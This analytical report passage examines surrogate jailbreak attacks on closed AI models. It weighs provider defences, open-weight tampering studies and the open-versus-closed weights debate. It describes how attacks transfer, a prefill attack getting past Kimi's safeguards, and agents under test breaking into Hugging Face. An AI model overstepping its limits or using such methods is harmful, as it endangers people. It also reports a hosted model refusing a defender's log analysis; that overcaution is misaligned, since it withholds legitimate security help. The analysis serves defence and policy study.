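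An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Resellers can pass requests from many hidden customers through one account. Criminals also steal the keys that software uses to log in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In November 2026, Anthropic began letting customers restrict their keys to chosen internet addresses.

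Providers can reserve their most dangerous models for selected customers. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation only in April 2026, for defensive cybersecurity work, and provides Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. An outsider can prepare an attack on such a model but cannot submit it. The restriction also excludes independent researchers who might have found the weakness before an attacker did.

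Anthropic reported that only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that case was distillation. The company selected the cases because they were notable, so the report doesn't show how often people misuse each model. Fable models are open to all customers, so restricted access can't fully explain why only one case involved these models.

### Patching known attacks

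A provider can respond to an attack by retraining the model, updating a filter or changing the API for all its customers at once, but only after it learns about the attack. OpenAI and Google did this after Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack.

A patch may also cover only one prompt or family of prompts, as the results for Grok 4.5 suggest, and the attacker can keep using the surrogate to look for replacements. However, the surrogate doesn't receive the patch, so attacks that no longer work on the closed model will still seem promising. To find out which attacks no longer work, the attacker has to send them to the provider, which gives the provider another chance to detect them through monitoring.

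Hurried patches can block harmless requests, and frequent changes make published experiments hard to repeat. Providers also retire old models. Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026 but lets researchers apply for continued access. This helps them repeat old experiments, but the company decides who gets access.

### Which conditions the defences block

A surrogate attack requires a suitable stand-in for the closed model, an attack that works on the stand-in, transfer of that attack to the closed model, and a way past the provider's safeguards. Providers can't stop attackers from finding an attack that works on the stand-in, because attackers test their prompts on their own machines. The table also includes content filters for comparison.

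| Defence | Condition it can block | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding token probabilities and reasoning | A suitable stand-in, by making a close copy harder to train | Existing open models may be close enough, and final answers can still serve as training text |
| Removing control over the answer's opening | Transfer, for attacks that need this control | Attacks contained entirely in the prompt |
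| Screening fine-tuning | Transfer, by keeping the target's refusals intact | Attacks that work on the unaltered model |
| Rate limits | A suitable stand-in, if the attacker has to distil one | A finished attack needs few requests |
| Account monitoring and bans | A suitable stand-in, for distillation, and a way past the safeguards, for repeated attempts | New accounts, resellers and prompts that work first time |
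| Altered answers for suspected distillers | A suitable stand-in | Campaigns the provider doesn't detect |
| Identity checks and restricted access | A way past the safeguards, by keeping the attacker from reaching the model | Stolen keys, resellers and injections through a victim's account |
| Limits on an agent's actions | A way past the safeguards, for prompt injection | Harmful actions that the agent is still allowed to take |
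| Patching | Transfer or a way past the safeguards, for known attacks | New attacks |
| Content filters | A way past the safeguards | Attacks adapted to the filter, and topics it doesn't cover |

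## Does keeping weights closed buy security?

Keeping a model's weights closed protects it in four ways. Attackers can't compute its gradients or retrain it to remove its refusals. The provider can also keep its filters and account monitoring in place, and can patch or withdraw the model. A surrogate attack directly affects only the first protection, because it gives the attacker gradients from a different model and doesn't change the closed one.

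### Four kinds of protection

*Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023) argued that attackers have an advantage when they know a model's design, weights and training procedure. This is almost certainly true for attacks on the open model itself.

How much of the advantage carries over to a closed model depends on the attack. Closed weights still seem to protect well against gibberish suffixes but poorly against images altered to make a model misdescribe them. Hiding the gradients may do little to stop readable jailbreaks, because an attacker can search for these prompts using only a model's answers.

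Retraining is a much bigger difference between open and closed models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of tampering with 21 open models, mostly by training them further. For each combination of method and model, they ran 40 trials and kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. That limit matters because some heavily altered models comply with every request but are no longer capable enough to help.

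All 21 models failed, each with at least one altered version that scored above 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks. Hossain and colleagues note that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while independent testers have found that the best ones last for several hundred.

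The University of Waterloo's August 2026 announcement of these results, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the models sound larger than they were. None of the 21 had more than eight billion weights, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion. Retraining a model as large as Kimi takes far more computing power.

An attacker may not need to retrain an open-weight model to get past its safeguards, though. In November 2026, FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of the requests when asked plainly. It gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time. Anthropic has removed customers' ability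 to write the opening of Claude's answers, but no developer can remove that ability from a model that people run on their own machines.

Keeping weights closed doesn't stop outsiders from retraining a model if the provider sells fine-tuning, as some do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that several demonstrations of tampering used these services. Providers can police retraining on their own services, but nobody can police it once the weights are public.

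Users can also switch off a filter that a developer publishes alongside an open model. They could remove the safety filter for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code, according to Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that many attacks that work through the input apply to both open and closed models, but that only open models are exposed to changes in their weights or internal states, and that their developers can't control who uses them or check inputs and outputs.

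The ability to patch or withdraw a model is probably the least appreciated benefit of keeping weights closed. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120B, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. For the same reason, *Security Stress Test* warns that a jailbreak for a released open model can keep working indefinitely once somebody shares it.

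All four protections depend on the weights staying secret. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within a week.

### Misusing an open model instead

For someone who wants harmful help, a closed model is worth attacking only if an altered open one can't help as much. Suppose the open model's help is worth V_open to the attacker, the closed model's help is worth V_closed, an attack on the closed model succeeds with probability p, and trying it costs C, including the risk of being noticed. Since the attacker can fall back on the open model after a failure, the gain from trying is

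p × (V_closed − V_open) − C

If the two models are equally useful, the gain is negative no matter how well attacks transfer. If the open model's help is worth 80 and the closed model's is worth 100, an attack that works 30% of the time gains the attacker 6 before costs. If the open model can't help with the task at all, V_open is zero and the gain rises to 30. A small difference in general ability can therefore matter a great deal for a particular task.

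The formula doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the closed model is itself the target.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied the direct route, in which an attacker trains the open model itself to do harm. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release it.

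This was a sensible test of direct misuse, and more demanding than checking whether the original model refuses, because it measured what gpt-oss could do once altered. It did not measure how useful gpt-oss would be for preparing attacks on other models. A model that is harmless by this test can still be useful for that purpose.

Attackers also appear to have misused open-weight models outside the laboratory. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public reports that the attackers used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the attackers did not have to get past a closed model's safeguards.

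### The current capability gap

The gap between open and closed models has narrowed to three or four months on general measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a panel led by Yoshua Bengio, put the best open models about a year behind closed ones, using 2025 data from Epoch AI's general capability index.

General indexes can understate gaps in the skills that matter to an attacker. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also lagged well behind on a set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails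 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack at least once. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports the agencies' view that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if given a way in and told what to do. The simulation was easier than real life in some respects, since nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards also allowed it to help develop attacks. A criminal who wants to break into a small firm would therefore have little reason to use a closed model, though someone looking for a new way into a well-maintained browser might still have one.

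The House committees say the assumption that Chinese models trail by six months "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). In September 2026, an American developer reported that this model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only by invitation five months earlier.

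A five-month delay is not much shorter than a six-month one, and Barry's estimate for Epoch AI still puts the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber skills. The example is better evidence of what restricting access achieved. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, which gave defenders about five months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a roughly comparable capability, as they could by the autumn. This is a real benefit if defenders used the time.

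The gap also depends on what developers of open models choose to release. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability. Protection from leaving knowledge out of training may last longer than protection from training a model to refuse. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering out narrower topics or toxic text. It is unclear how well this works for hacking, where attack and defence use much of the same knowledge.

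If other open developers follow Moonshot's example, direct misuse of open models becomes less attractive. But closed models would then be the only source of the strongest cyber skills, so attackers would have more reason to target them, with or without surrogate models.

### Do open releases weaken closed models?

Seger and colleagues argued that keeping weights closed improves security. They listed attacks on unaltered models among the dangers of open release, and cited Zou and colleagues' suffixes as evidence that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others". Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan made a similar claim in 2026 about jailbreaks found on small open models.

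The evidence for the 2023 version of this claim has not held up well. Seger and colleagues described the suffixes as reliable and as working on Claude, although they had almost never worked on Claude 2. Suffixes have also mostly transferred poorly to newer closed models. Readable prompts and altered images now support the general claim better than suffixes do.

The argument against releasing another open model has to show both that attacks transfer from open models and that the new release would give attackers something they don't already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added risk the marginal risk, and defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already allow.

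*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step framework by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues for assessing the risks of open models. An analyst specifies the threat, then examines the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then gathers evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to published research on open models, they often found the evidence lacking.

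For surrogates, the added risk can be written as

added risk = P(A or B) − P(A)

where A means that the attacker succeeds with existing tools, and B means that the attacker succeeds by using the new model as a surrogate. In an invented example, existing tools get harmful answers to 40% of requests and the new surrogate gets them for 50%, with 35% of requests falling to both. Together they work on 55%, so the release adds 15 percentage points. A study that tested only the new surrogate would report 50%.

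Attackers can already target a closed model directly or use any published open model as a surrogate, so another surrogate helps them least where the closed model is already easy to attack directly.

Nobody has published a measurement of this for a recent release, and the closest evidence is mixed. Adding a second surrogate made Zou and colleagues' suffixes work much better on Claude 1, but using eight surrogates did not make Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images transfer to unrelated models.

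Surrogates also create a problem for the framework, which measures how much risk an open model adds to a baseline that includes closed models. If attacks transfer, releasing an open model also makes the closed models easier to misuse, which raises the baseline risk. An assessment of only the open model's capabilities, such as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, would miss this.

When every developer compares its model with those already available, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raised some measure of risk by 3%, the last would leave it 34% higher than at the start. Still, blaming the newest model for everything that older ones already make possible would not help anyone decide whether to publish it.

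### Secrecy, openness and Kerckhoffs's principle

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the best-known recent statement of the other side. It says closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It compares open weights to open-source software, where transparency has proved more secure than obscurity, and argues that more people should be able to test and strengthen the models society relies on.

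In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies that had signed the letter by early August, and interpreted it as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on open models. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI and Google did, although both keep their strongest models closed. Many of the signers sell chips, computing services or products that benefit from free models, so the letter is partly a commercial argument.

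It also concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can withdraw them and altered versions are hard to trace. It does not list attacks that transfer to closed models among those risks.

The contrast between transparency and obscurity goes back to cryptography. In 1883, the linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Secrets leak, and an army can change a key in minutes but can't easily replace a whole system. Cryptographers adopted the principle and now publish their designs so that others can try to break them, and people trust the ciphers that survive.

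The principle is a fair warning to providers of closed models, because a provider that relies on nobody knowing how its model works is vulnerable if a public model works in much the same way. Anthropic's first bounty programme came close to good practice, because the company told participants how its classifiers were designed and kept only the trained models private.

However, the analogy fails in several places. A cipher's designers can publish everything except a small secret key, but a model has no equivalent of that key. Its weights contain both its abilities and its refusals, so publishing them leaves nothing secret to keep the model secure.

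Private weights also provide weaker secrecy than a cryptographic key, because a model can be useful to an attacker without matching the target exactly. With a modern cipher, decrypting a message with a key that has one wrong digit produces gibberish, so an almost correct key is useless. But an attacker with a model somewhat like the target may be able to use it to develop an attack that works some of the time. Surrogate attacks are possible only because of this difference.

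Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that a design can be made strong enough to survive publication. Some ciphers have withstood decades of public attack, but nobody has yet produced a language model that keeps refusing harmful requests once an attacker holds its weights, as Hossain and colleagues' results show. Publishing a broken cipher is useful because everyone can stop using it, whereas a model still works after its safeguards are removed, so publishing it gives people a tool they can use.

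Seger and colleagues raise a related objection to the comparison with open-source software. Programmers can often fix a software bug quickly, and users install the new version. Flaws in a model take longer to study, and the fixes are seldom simple. The developer also can't make other people update their copies, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues therefore expect openness to help attackers more than defenders as models become more capable. For external checks, they prefer giving approved researchers and auditors deeper access to a model without publishing it.

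Their argument is strongest for flaws in the open model itself, but transfer can also help defenders of closed models. If an open and a closed model share a weakness, an outside researcher can find it on the open one without special access, and the closed model's provider can then fix it for every customer at once. Much of what outsiders know about why jailbreaks work comes from open models, and Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a model whose release made independent safety research near the frontier possible. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on who finds the weakness first and whether the provider acts on the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that providers don't always act.

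In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng argues that open models make cyber defence easier and that openness makes technology safer in general. He cites an attack in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with a commercially hosted model, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company then used the open model GLM-5.2, which also let it keep the records and stolen credentials on its own machines.

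The incident is good evidence for the first conclusion, because refusals that didn't distinguish defenders from attackers hindered the defender, and an open model provided a way around them. It is much weaker evidence for the second. The agents attacked without anyone having jailbroken them through a surrogate, so the case doesn't show how well closed weights keep outsiders from misusing a model. The attacker in South Korea reportedly used the same freedom from refusals that helped Hugging Face.

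### What official reports have said

Governments have mostly worried about direct misuse. In 2023, a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published its report in July 2024. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act on them, but did not call for immediate restrictions. The best open models then were much less capable than today's, so the recommendation is now mainly of historical interest.

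*International AI Safety Report 2026* says a key gap in the evidence is how well technical measures against misuse of open models work in practice. It says developers have begun to use such measures, including in gpt-oss, but bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. Filling this gap would tell us about misuse of the open model itself, but the effect on closed models would still be unknown.

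The House committees' report of November 2026 has a more alarmed tone and a narrower subject, American companies' use of Chinese open models. According to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar wrote it, drawing on hearings, classified briefings and information from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. The report says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. It also warns of growing dependence on Chinese suppliers and of behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. None of its five findings is about using open models to attack closed ones.

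According to one of the five, though, much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, keeping weights closed has not stopped competitors from copying some of the models' capabilities.

The committees also want the United States to build a competitive alternative to the Chinese models. If American companies publish that model's weights, attackers could use it as a surrogate as easily as any other open model, and it might be more closely related to the closed models that American businesses use.

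### Open relatives of closed models

On current evidence, the open-weight models that OpenAI and Google publish don't seem to make their closed models much more vulnerable than other open models already do. The few available comparisons show no clear advantage for attacks developed on an open model from the same company, though none covers the newest models.

The risk is probably greater for companies that build a closed product directly on somebody else's open model. *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which sells the coding tool Cursor, disclosed only later that its own model was built on Kimi. Outsiders can download Kimi, though not Anysphere's version of it. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, many attacks that failed on unrelated models worked on versions of the same model that had received different further training.

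Keeping the origin of such a model secret would be a weak defence of the kind Kerckhoffs warned about, because employees, partners or the model's own answers may reveal it. A company in this position gets less security from closed weights than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and depends more on filters, monitoring and limits on what the product can do. Further training can help if it changes how the model responds to attacks, as Du and colleagues' defence did for suffix attacks on three small models.

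A developer that plans to release an open-weight relative of its own closed model has both sets of weights, unlike outsiders. Before the release, it could test whether attacks that work on the open model also work on the closed one, and whether they work more often than attacks from models that are already public. The second comparison measures marginal risk. It would need to include the product's filters, because a difference between the bare models may disappear once the filters are running.

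If the test found a problem, the developer could strengthen or replace the closed model before publishing the open one, delaying the release if necessary. The order matters because the developer can't take back the open model once it is released, although it can still change the closed one.
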